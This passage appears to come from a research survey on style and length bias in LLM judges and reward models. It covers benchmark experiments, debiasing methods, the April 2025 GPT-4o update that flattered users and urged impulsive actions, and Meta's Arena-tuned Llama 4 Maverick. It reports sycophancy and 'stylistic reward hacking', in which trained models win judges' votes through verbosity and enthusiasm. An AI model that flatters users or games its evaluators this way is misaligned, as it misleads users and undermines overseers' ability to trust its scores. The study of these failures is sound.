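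The crowd's ratings imply that a 100-word answer with major errors would beat a correct 50-word answer about 58% of the time. The experts' ratings imply 31%, but their figures are rough because they judged only 200 pairs. GPT-4 ranked the answer with several minor errors above the short correct one, followed by the one with major errors and then the ungrammatical one.

Some of this preference for length may be reasonable, because an answer half as long usually contains less advice. Wu and Aji therefore asked for separate ratings of accuracy, helpfulness and language. On accuracy alone, GPT-4 reversed its earlier ranking and rated short correct answers (1158) well above longer ones with minor errors (993). Crowd raters gave nearly the same accuracy ratings to short answers with major errors (955) and short correct ones (963). Asking about accuracy separately helps only if the judge checks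 for errors and can spot them.

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) made similar changes to one model's answers and measured how much its score from an LLM judge dropped.

| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Blander, more repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

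These losses are relative, so a model that started at 40 would drop to about 35 with the factual errors and to less than 2 with the sarcasm. The comparison is a little unfair, because one changed fact leaves most of an answer intact while sarcasm affects every sentence. But an answer to a medical or legal question can be useless if its main fact is wrong, and the judge deducted very little for the factual errors.

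Feuer and colleagues also asked four judge models for separate verdicts on style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness. The style verdict correlated at 0.999 with the overall verdict, compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. These correlations are weaker evidence than the rewriting experiment that style determined the overall verdict, because a judge that favors an answer may rate it higher on everything.

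Their claim that judges' preferences do not correlate with knowledge and safety is also too strong. Across eight leading models, scores from one popular LLM judge correlated at 0.40 and 0.51 with scores on two collections of tests with known answers. With only eight models, a correlation of 0.40 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to nearly 0.9.

### Style-controlled tests of reward models

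Reward models are the judges that matter most for training. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested nearly 40 of them on about 1,300 prompts covering chat, code, mathematics and safety. Each prompt has a right and a wrong answer, each written in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with headings and other formatting. Pairing every right version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons. The styles match in the three "normal" comparisons, the right answer has the more elaborate style in the three "easy" ones, and the wrong answer does in the three "hard" ones.

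| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |

Skywork had the best average, but on hard comparisons, where the wrong answer looks better, its accuracy was only 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code. Both figures are well below 50% because Skywork could judge little from the content and usually chose by style. A reward model that ignored content and always chose the fancier answer would score 100% on easy comparisons and 0% on hard ones. Its average would be 50%, the same as for random guessing, so the separate figures are needed to show the bias. The bias doesn't always favour elaborate answers, since SOLAR did better on the hard comparisons than on the easy ones.

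GPT-4o produced the concise versions by summarizing the detailed ones, and a summary of a proof or calculation may omit steps that a grader needs to check it. Some of the drop from normal to hard accuracy could therefore come from reward models reasonably giving lower scores to solutions with missing steps. But missing steps can't explain the whole pattern. In one example about Schrödinger's cat, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence and 4.47 to a version that wrongly named quantum entanglement as the principle. Adding a few words about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics raised the wrong version's score to 4.66.

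Liu and colleagues then checked whether the scores predict what happens in training. They compared four reward models' scores with the performance of policies that other researchers had trained on them. *RM-Bench* scores had a correlation of 0.55 (p = 0.07) with the policies' results in mathematics, code and safety, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench, an older test without style controls. This is a promising sign that style bias in a reward model matters for skills, but the comparison covered only four reward models and used hard accuracy on *RM-Bench* for mathematics and safety but normal accuracy for code. A fixed set of answers also cannot show how a reward model will score the new kinds of answers that a policy learns to write.

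Researchers still use *RM-Bench*. *AdaJudge* (2026) presents a method for building reward models and tests it on benchmarks including *RM-Bench* and JudgeBench, which measures whether a judge ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one.

### When length is part of the quality

The main objection to style control is that longer answers are sometimes better. In the invented example, A's lead fell from 49 points to 18 once the regression accounted for length. The 31 points it removed could have been a reward for padding, or they could have reflected real quality if A's answers were longer because it had checked its working and explained the result. The votes could be exactly the same in both cases. LMSYS acknowledges this problem, which arises because nobody assigned the lengths at random.

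Scale AI's control for loading time may have penalized a model for reasoning that improved its answers. The versions of Claude that reasoned before answering did better on difficult prompts than the ordinary versions, but they were also slower. Controlling for loading time lowered one of them, Claude Opus 4.1, from second place to seventh.

Style control can also remove too little. Until 2025, Arena's regression had no term for tone, so any votes a model won through enthusiasm counted towards its strength. A single coefficient for all prompts is also an average, which may not suit any particular kind of question. Style control can therefore remove too much for some models and too little for others.

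A benchmark that lets a model gain 14 points by being asked for more detail will push developers towards longer answers, whether or not users benefit. Defenders of the method reasonably argue that even an imperfect correction weakens this incentive. Publishing rankings both with and without the controls also helps. ChatGPT-4o led both in August 2024, so its lead did not depend on how much of its length was useful.

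A randomized trial would separate style from content more completely. Arena could randomly show voters either a model's full answer or a shorter version that makes the same claims. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run trials of this kind. The rewriting experiments by Wu and Aji, Feuer and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues already do something similar on a small scale. In those experiments, extra words can't justify a preference for a plainly wrong answer.

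### Why a corrected ranking can miss a damaged skill

Even perfect style control would only correct the ranking. The ranked models usually differ in size and pretraining as well as in how much preference training they have had, so we can't tell from a low score what a model could do before that training.

Damage to one skill may also go unnoticed because few votes test it. Only 4.0% of the prompts on Scale AI's leaderboard are reasoning tasks and 12.4% are coding. If preference training damaged a model's reasoning so badly that its win rate on reasoning prompts fell from 50% to 20%, while its win rate on other prompts stayed at 50%, its overall win rate would fall only to 48.8%, or by about 8 Elo points. The leaderboard's margins of error are typically 5 to 10 points. The drop could be even smaller in practice, because voters often miss mistakes, as the readers in Wen and colleagues' experiment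 did.

Testing a model on questions with known answers, both before and after training, avoids these problems. Feuer and colleagues did this for three 8-billion-parameter models, each trained with DPO on the same preference data. They measured world knowledge as an average over several tests, with a margin of error of about 0.5 points on each score.

| Starting model | World knowledge | LLM judge's score |
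|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

All three models scored higher with the judge but lost 1.0 to 1.8 points in knowledge. Safety scores rose by 0.4 to 5.0 points, and changes in instruction following were within the margin of error. The experiment had no control trained on style-neutral preferences, so the loss in knowledge could have come from the preference for style, from other features of the data or from DPO itself. Feuer and colleagues use the phrase "stylistic reward hacking" for the verbose, blandly polite answers that let a small model outrank GPT-4 with such a judge.

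## Evidence from released chatbots and leaderboard tuning

Most of the controlled experiments used small models and simplified rewards. Companies train much larger models, partly on the reactions of real users, so their chatbots help test whether the same problems arise in practice. Two of the best-documented cases date from April 2025. OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, and Meta entered a specially tuned model on Chatbot Arena that ranked far above the one it released.

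### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had decided this was unacceptable, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, its first public explanation, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which led to answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

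OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account on 2 May. OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on a weighted mix of reward signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

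Changes that are harmless separately can together make training favour flattering answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering answer 1.5 points higher. If the ratings get 30% of the weight, the candid answer still leads by 0.25 points (0.70 − 0.45). Now suppose another change halves the candid answer's lead on the primary signal to 0.5 points. Without the ratings, the candid answer would still be ahead, but with them the flattering answer leads by 0.10 points (0.45 − 0.35), and training starts to favour it.

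OpenAI's checks before launch included automatic tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. The automatic test results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy and launched the model based on the users' response. The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because its measures of success included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a model trained to earn those ratings should do well on them.

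OpenAI's two statements document a greater willingness to please users but no loss of accuracy in coding, mathematics or factual tasks, so any loss of knowledge or skill is speculation. Without test scores, which neither statement gives, the good results on the automatic tests are only weak evidence that these skills survived. Sycophancy can itself cause factual errors when a user has a false belief, as it did in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, but OpenAI published no measurement of how often the update caused such errors.

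The role of the reward is uncertain because OpenAI also changed the system prompt. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's Aidan McLaughlin as saying that the update's original system message had unintended effects. A leaked copy included an instruction to adapt to the user's tone and preference. Some of the flattery may therefore have come from that instruction rather than from the reward.

### A style reward that spread

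OpenAI later found that its models had begun to use "goblin" and "gremlin" in metaphors because of a particular reward. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the habit came from training for "Nerdy", a personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the Nerdy reward tended to favour answers with either word over other answers to the same problem.

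The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so Nerdy responses averaged nearly 80 times as many as other responses. The personality's system prompt, which asked for playful language, explains some of that difference. But during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the Nerdy prompt, although the reward applied only to answers written with it. OpenAI thinks later training then reinforced the habit, because the examples for supervised fine-tuning included answers written by its models. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it used the words even more, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against them to Codex, its coding tool.

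This is unusually direct evidence that rewarding style on some prompts can change a model's answers to other prompts, including coding ones. But the habit that spread was a choice of metaphor, and OpenAI reports no loss of accuracy from it. The company also says the problem was hard to spot because it didn't appear as a sudden fall in a test score.

### Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* announced a family of publicly downloadable models on 5 April 2025. It gave an Arena score of 1417 for one of them, Maverick, but attributed the score to "an experimental chat version". That version ranked second, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when Arena added it, according to a user's post reproduced in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

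In a statement that Willison reproduces, Arena said that Meta's interpretation of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". Arena changed its rules and published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta told The Verge that the model was a chat-optimized version and that it was testing several versions. The article adds that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customized models.

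In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) used the published conversations to measure how the two versions differed. They gave the released, downloadable version the same prompts and had Gemini-2.5-Flash decide which reply in each pair showed more of a given trait. The score is the share of pairs in which the experimental version showed more of the trait, minus the share in which the released version did, so a score of 1 would mean the experimental version showed more of it in every pair.

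| Trait | Score |
|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.97 |
| More bold and italic text | 0.96 |
| More enthusiastic | 0.95 |
| More engagement with the user | 0.95 |
| Acknowledges limitations or uncertainty more | −0.03 |
| Follows the requested output format more strictly | −0.14 |
| More formal | −0.37 |

The first few differences appeared in almost every pair. The score for output format suggests a practical drawback, since a program that expects a particular format may not be able to use a chattier answer. However, this effect is much smaller than the stylistic differences and depends on another language model's judgement. These scores also don't show which version was more accurate.

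Arena's voters tend to reward length and formatting, but also factual correctness. Findeis and colleagues compared the same kind of trait judgements with people's votes in a sample of 10,000 Arena conversations from 2024. Structured formatting scored 0.17, verbosity 0.16 and factual correctness 0.11.

The experimental Maverick fell only from second place to fifth when Arena applied its style control, which adjusts for length and formatting, according to The Decoder. The released version ranked 32nd, so length and formatting probably explain only part of the gap between the two versions. The rest could come from the experimental version's enthusiasm, which the control didn't cover, or from better answers. Arena cautions that its later analysis of tone was observational, and that a positive tone may go along with better answers.

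Meta customized the experimental version to win votes, not the released one, so the released model's low rank isn't evidence of damage from style tuning. The experimental version's popularity also doesn't show whether it became worse at mathematics, coding or factual questions. Elsewhere in its training, Meta found that SFT and DPO could restrict what a model tried during later reinforcement learning, which lowered accuracy, particularly in reasoning, coding and mathematics. Meta removed more than half of its SFT data as too easy and used only light DPO at the end. It gives no figures for the loss of accuracy and doesn't link it to style.

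### Choosing and training models for the Arena

A company can also tune for a leaderboard by testing many versions and releasing the most popular. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) counted 27 private Meta models on Arena's main leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4. Choosing the most popular version is best-of-$n$ sampling applied to whole models, and some of the gain would be luck. If 27 identical models each had a score with a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average.

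LMArena disputes how much this matters. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the inflation at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and notes that it disappears as new votes arrive. This is a good response to the concern that a version won by luck, but if it won because voters liked its style, new voters would probably like it too, and its advantage would remain.

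The paper's training experiment is more relevant to accuracy. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model on three data mixtures, in which 0%, 30% or 70% of the data came from Arena contests and the rest from a general collection that included mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. They tested the models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o judging each answer against one from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They also used MMLU to see whether any improvement carried over to a different kind of test.

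| Arena data in training | ArenaHard win rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Raising the share of Arena data in the training mixture from zero to 70% increased the win rate on the Arena-like test by 112% in relative terms, while the MMLU score fell by 0.6 points. The gain did not carry over to MMLU, but it is much less clear that Arena data reduced knowledge. If it had, the model with 70% Arena data should have lost the most, but the model with 30% lost more, at 2.1 points. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so that drop is too large to come from the choice of questions, but each mixture had only one training run, and another run might have given a different result.

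The three models differed in more than style. Arena data replaced some of the mathematics and code examples, which could lower a score even if the Arena answers had a neutral tone. The gain on ArenaHard may also partly reflect practice on the sort of questions Arena users ask. The paper reports that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025.

LMArena objects that the 112% figure comes from a fixed test with an automatic judge and no human votes, so it doesn't show that a model would gain as much on the Arena itself. The objection is fair, and the judge, GPT-4o, may have rewarded style more or less than people would. The conference paper *The Leaderboard Illusion* concludes in its abstract that Arena's policies lead to overfitting "rather than general model quality". A multiple-choice test like MMLU can't establish that on its own. The experiment also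 used supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't optimize a reward, so it doesn't demonstrate reward hacking.

### What developers test when they change tone

After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat problems with personality, reliability and hallucination (stating invented facts) as reasons to block a release. The *GPT-5 System Card* lists reduced hallucination and sycophancy among that model's improvements. In October 2025, the *Addendum to the GPT-5 system card* added tests of mental health conversations and emotional reliance on ChatGPT, and compared the default model before and after an update.

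That November, an OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that warmth and sycophancy come from different behaviours in the model (*The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality*, 2025). The spokesperson said that because OpenAI can train and test them separately, a model can become friendlier without becoming less accurate. The warmth experiments don't rule this out, but the quoted statement includes no results.

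OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant* (2026) describes a model update, released in March, that was aimed at tone, relevance and conversational flow, with fewer unnecessary caveats. According to eWeek's *GPT-5.3 Instant Arrives*, hallucination rates on questions in areas such as medicine, law and finance fell by 26.8% with web search and 19.7% without it. On conversations where users had reported factual errors, they fell by 22.5% with search and 9.6% without it. All four figures are relative reductions.

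The figures show that a company can make a chatbot's tone smoother and improve its factual accuracy in the same release. They don't rule out that the new tone added errors, because OpenAI also improved other things, including how the model uses search results. If those other changes had reduced errors by 25% and the new tone had added some back, the published result could still be a 20% reduction.

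Other tests measure safety rather than accuracy. In July 2026, *GPT-Live* compared OpenAI's new voice models with its old ones on difficult conversations. The main model's score for handling emotional reliance fell from 0.88 to 0.82, while its score for handling illicit requests rose from 0.74 to 0.97. Such tests could show that a friendlier voice encourages dependence, but they don't measure whether it gives more wrong answers.

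Test results can also depend on how much reasoning a model does. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, which covers an August 2026 update to ChatGPT, reports safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, because that setting represents most use, and capability tests at the highest, to find the upper limit of what the model can do. The capability tests could therefore miss a loss that affects only quick replies. For example, a warm model might accept a user's mistake when it answers at once but catch it when it reasons for longer.

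### The missing control models

Outsiders can't tell which change caused which effect in these releases, because companies seldom disclose their training data or the weights they give to different rewards. For GPT-4o, a proper control would be a model with every change in the April update except the reward based on user ratings. OpenAI may already have suitable models, since it says it often tests small training changes independently before combining them.

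Outsiders can no longer run the experimental version of Maverick, but they could mark both versions' answers to the checkable questions in the conversations that Arena published. This would show whether the more popular version was less accurate on those questions. To attribute any difference to style, they would still need Meta to disclose how it trained the two versions.

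## Methods that remove style from the reward

If a biased reward teaches a model to pad its answers, one remedy is to remove the bias from the reward before training. Researchers have been trying this since at least 2023, mostly for length, which is the easiest style feature to measure. They usually judge the result by the reward model's accuracy or by how often people or GPT-4 prefer the trained model's answers. Few have tested the trained model on mathematics, and even fewer on coding.

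### Subtracting a length penalty

The simplest correction charges an answer for each character or token:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \alpha\,|y|,$$

where $|y|$ is the answer's length and $\alpha$ is the price per unit. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, tested a price of 0.001 points per character. The table applies it to two questions with invented scores.

| Question | Answer | Characters | Score before | Score after |
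|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | Correct sentence | 100 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| What is the capital of Australia? | The same fact, padded | 900 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Prove that √2 is irrational | Bare assertion | 200 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Prove that √2 is irrational | Complete proof | 1,400 | 2.4 | 1.0 |

The penalty corrects the first ranking but makes the second one wrong. The answer with the proof started 0.9 points ahead, but the penalty for its extra 1,200 characters lowered its score by 1.2 points, so training on these scores would teach the model to skip the proof. A length penalty reverses a ranking whenever the longer answer's lead is smaller than $\alpha$ times the difference in length, whatever the extra text contains.

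Choosing $\alpha$ is also difficult because reward models use different scales. If a second reward model gave scores ten times as large, the padded answer about Australia would still win under the same penalty, by 24.1 to 19.9. Huang and colleagues ran into this problem when they measured how much a chatbot's win rate, as judged by a reward model, changed when the chatbot was told to write more or less. With the fixed penalty, their index of this sensitivity ranged from 12% to 38% across eight reward models. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) add in *ODIN* that the relation between reward and length keeps changing as the model's answers change, so a penalty that suits the start of training may not suit the end.

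Length penalties are still in use. For example, Shi and colleagues' empathy training in 2026 penalized only answers longer than 768 tokens. A threshold like this doesn't affect answers of ordinary length, but it can still penalize an answer that has to be long.

### Correcting length inside DPO

DPO has no separate score from which to subtract a penalty. Park and colleagues therefore put the penalty into the objective from which DPO is derived, and obtained this loss for a chosen answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$:

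$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]+\alpha\big(|y^+|-|y^-|\big)\right).$$

The new term makes the model learn more from pairs in which raters preferred the shorter answer. At the start of training the square bracket is zero, so ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. With $\alpha = 0.01$, one of the values Park and colleagues used for dialogues, a pair gets a weight of $\sigma(-0.5) = 0.38$ if the chosen answer is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one, and 0.62 if it is 50 tokens shorter.

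At a given $\beta$, the length penalty made answers much shorter without significantly changing the win rate. Raising $\beta$, which strengthens the KL penalty, can also shorten answers, but it limits every other change to the model. When Park and colleagues compared runs with similar answer lengths, those with a length penalty and a small $\beta$ had win rates nearly 20% higher on dialogues and nearly 15% higher on summaries than those with a large $\beta$ and no length penalty. Answer length and distance from the starting model were only weakly related, so the KL penalty is a poor substitute for a length penalty.

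*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* takes a different approach. An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so a longer answer contributes more terms to the loss. If the shorter answer in a pair has $\ell$ tokens, the method gives less weight to everything after token $\ell$ in the longer one:

$$\log \hat\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{i \le \ell}\log p_i + \lambda\sum_{i > \ell}\log p_i ,$$

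where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ given the text before it. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives ordinary DPO, and setting it to 0 ignores the excess completely. If the chosen answer has 300 tokens and the rejected one 200, then with $\lambda = 0.5$ the last 100 tokens count half as much as the others. This doesn't mark down long answers as such. However, the final result of a worked solution usually comes near the end, where the method gives it less weight. The paper nevertheless reports better reasoning than with ordinary DPO. It also finds that more capable starting models are less sensitive to length during DPO.

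### Separate outputs for quality and length

Another approach trains one part of the reward model to capture length and then discards that part. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, used a "product of experts", in which two models jointly predict the raters' choices:

$$\hat r(x,y) \;\propto\; r_{\text{main}}(x,y)\times r_{\text{bias}}(x,y).$$

The main expert had 7 billion parameters and the bias expert had 560 million. The bias expert's smaller size, higher learning rate and random input noise should all push it towards crude features such as length. If the bias expert already accounts for the raters' preference for long answers, the main expert gains little by learning it too. Only the main expert then supplies the reward for PPO.

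In one set of runs, answers averaged 513 tokens before PPO, 689 after PPO with an ordinary reward model and 586 after PPO with the product of experts. Human raters gave the product of experts a win rate of 57% against ordinary PPO, counting ties as half. The method only partly separated reward from length. The rank correlation between them fell from 0.39 to 0.24 for one reward model, but only from 0.26 to 0.24 for another.

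The bias expert also predicted the raters' choices almost as well as the main expert did, with about 66.6% accuracy against 67.5%. Chosen and rejected answers in this dataset differ little in average length, so the bias expert had probably learned much more than length. Discarding it may have removed some useful information about quality.

*ODIN* uses a single reward model with two outputs, $r^Q$ for quality and $r^L$ for length. In simplified form, its loss is

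$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}(r^Q + r^L) \;+\; \lambda_L\big(|\rho(r^Q,|y|)| - \rho(r^L,|y|)\big) \;+\; \lambda_O\,|W_Q W_L^{\top}|.$$

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, applied to the sum of the two outputs. In the second term, $\rho$ is each output's correlation with length. Training pushes it towards 0 for the quality output and towards 1 for the length output. The third term keeps the weights of the two outputs, $W_Q$ and $W_L$, perpendicular so that the outputs rely on different features. Reinforcement learning then uses only the quality output, $r^Q$.

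The quality output had a correlation of −0.03 with length and predicted raters' choices with 69.2% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for an ordinary reward model. But when raters had preferred the shorter answer, its accuracy was only 45.4%, which is better than the ordinary model's 39.3% but still below chance. One possible reason is that training calculates the correlation over answers to many different prompts. A reward can be unrelated to length across all of them and still favour the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

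Chen and colleagues also tested the trained policies on four benchmarks. The table compares Vicuna-7B, their starting model, with two policies whose answers averaged about 260 tokens.

| Test | Before RLHF | RLHF with ODIN | RLHF with ordinary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning) | 36.9 | 37.1 | 37.6 |
| DROP | 29.0 | 28.9 | 28.3 |
| MMLU | 49.8 | 49.9 | 50.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 32.7 | 34.6 | 33.7 |

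In this comparison, the ordinary policy was slightly ahead of ODIN's on two of the four tests, although the paper states that ODIN's policies could do better at every length. More importantly, the ordinary policy had lost less than a point on any of the tests, so ODIN had almost no damage to prevent. Chen and colleagues had also picked policies that balanced win rate and length well, which leaves out the worst cases of padding. None of the four tests involves writing code, and DROP is the closest to mathematics.

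### Correcting scores by regression

A developer can also correct the scores of a finished reward model. Huang and colleagues assume that each score is the sum of the answer's true quality and a bonus that depends only on length. They estimate the bonus from the average score of answers with similar lengths and subtract it.

Huang and colleagues subtract from each answer's score the average score of answers of about the same length. Suppose a 500-character answer scores 2.0 and answers of about that length average 1.5, while a 2,000-character answer scores 3.0 and answers of about that length average 2.8. The corrected scores are 0.5 and 0.2, so the shorter answer wins. To estimate each average, they fit a line to the scores of answers of similar length, giving the most weight to the closest. Correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor. The scores themselves determine the size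 of the correction, so there is no need to choose $\alpha$. Their index of sensitivity to writing more or less stayed between 9% and 12% for all eight reward models.

On RewardBench, the correction raised the scores of 33 reward models by an average of 2.9 points, although five of them got slightly worse. Part of the gain may come from the benchmark's correct answers tending to be shorter. Always choosing the shorter answer would be right 60% of the time on RewardBench, and 90% of the time on its hardest set of chat questions. The best results came from subtracting 1.4 times the estimated bonus, which gives short answers a slight advantage. Correcting for headings, lists and bold text as well as length gave a smaller gain (2.6 points) than correcting for length alone.

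Huang and colleagues then trained models with the corrected scores. They used a reward model to score five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, paired the best answer with the worst, and ran DPO on the pairs. The table shows how the correction changed the results. The win rates are AlpacaEval's length-controlled ones.

| Trained model and reward model | Win rate, original → corrected | Average characters, original → corrected |
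|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, FsfairX | 41.8% → 51.4% | 2,404 → 1,867 |
| Llama-3-8B, GRM | 41.0% → 50.5% | 2,438 → 1,858 |
| Gemma-2-9B, FsfairX | 62.8% → 69.5% | 2,365 → 1,798 |
| Gemma-2-9B, GRM | 63.2% → 70.5% | 2,106 → 1,780 |

They also reported an average over eight benchmarks, including GSM8K and MMLU but no coding test. DPO lowered this average, most clearly for Gemma, which fell from 63.7 to 55.3 when they used FsfairX's original scores to choose the pairs. Correcting the scores reduced the drop, as did a simple length penalty.

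Huang and colleagues' comparison is better evidence of lost accuracy than any win rate. Each model's runs had the same starting point, candidate answers and training settings, and differed only in which answers the reward model picked, so a preference for length seems to have caused some of the loss. But an average over eight tests doesn't show whether mathematics scores recovered. It also doesn't show whether the model kept more of its skill or only wrote answers that an automatic grader could read more easily. Huang and colleagues suspect that a higher learning rate made Gemma's losses larger, so the size of the effect may differ in other training runs.

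### Removing a direction inside the reward model

A regression sees only an answer's length and score. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues instead changed the reward model's internal activations. They took the activations $h$ that the reward model computes at the end of an answer, just before turning them into a score, and averaged them separately over verbose and concise correct answers to the same questions. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction $p$ for verbosity. Projecting it out leaves

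$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p ,$$

and the reward model calculates its score from $h'$. If $p$ were (1, 0) and $h$ were (3, 4), $h'$ would be (0, 4), so verbosity along that direction could no longer affect the score.

The method was tested on GSM8K. A language model wrote a correct and an incorrect solution to each problem, both averaging about 180 words, and then expanded the correct one to about 480 words without changing the answer. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one, before and after applying the method.

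| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |

The four newer reward models were biased against long answers, and often ranked a wrong solution above a correct one because the correct one was wordy. Removing the direction helped three of them significantly and left their accuracy on concise solutions nearly unchanged. DeBERTa had the older bias toward long answers. It was no better than chance when the solutions were similar in length, so its 83.7% accuracy came from choosing the longer one, which usually happened to be correct. Removing the direction took away this shortcut rather than any skill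 at mathematics, and DeBERTa's accuracy fell to 46.6%.

These conditions favour the method, because the verbosity direction also came from GSM8K solutions. On RewardBench 2, a broader test, removing the direction lowered the five models' average accuracy from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues had set 5 points as the largest acceptable loss. That limit is rather generous, because only about 5 points separate the top five models on that leaderboard.

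They didn't train a policy with the corrected rewards. In their closest test, a small Llama model wrote 64 solutions to each of 807 new GSM8K problems, and each reward model picked one. The correction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, but the whole gain came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other four changed by at most 0.2 points. Ordinary solutions to the same problem probably vary too little in length for the newer models' bias to matter much.

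Huang and colleagues' regression lowered the average to 61.2% in the same test, and AllenAI's model fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. One possible reason is that the regression pools answers to all the questions. Harder problems tend to have longer solutions and may get lower scores. If they do, the regression would treat the lower scores as a penalty for length and give every long answer a bonus to offset it. Among 64 solutions to the same problem, the bonus would favour padded ones.

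The same technique worked for hedging. Removing the hedging direction cut the average penalty on hedged correct answers from 22.6 points to about zero.

Removing a single direction failed for agreement with the user. On BIG-bench, a collection of reasoning tasks, removing an "agreement" direction from Skywork-Qwen-8B meant that a user's wrong suggestion misled it 16.0% of the time, down from 36.5%. But when the reward model would otherwise have been wrong, a user's correct suggestion helped it only 16.8% of the time, down from 57.0%. On GSM8K, the removal made AllenAI's model more likely to accept a wrong suggestion. Fein and colleagues conclude that these reward models represent agreement along with useful signals, so removing a single direction can't separate them. Ibrahim and colleagues found some of their largest losses when users stated false beliefs, so this failure limits what the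 technique could do about the harms of warmth.

### Changing the training data

The newer reward models probably penalize long answers because of an earlier attempt at debiasing. Their developers selected the training data to remove a bias toward long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this could have overcorrected.

Developers can balance the data by dropping some of the pairs in which the longer answer won. If the longer answer won in 66 of 100 pairs, as in ODIN's test data, dropping 32 of those 66 leaves 34 pairs where it won and 34 where it lost, so a reward model can no longer beat chance just by favoring longer answers. But this discards about a third of the data, including pairs where the longer answer won because it was more complete. According to *ODIN*, when Singhal and colleagues tried to fix the reward model in this and similar ways, it either became less accurate or still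 correlated substantially with length. Developers have kept using the practice despite those results, and the Skywork and AllenAI reward models, which use it, were among the strongest available in 2026.

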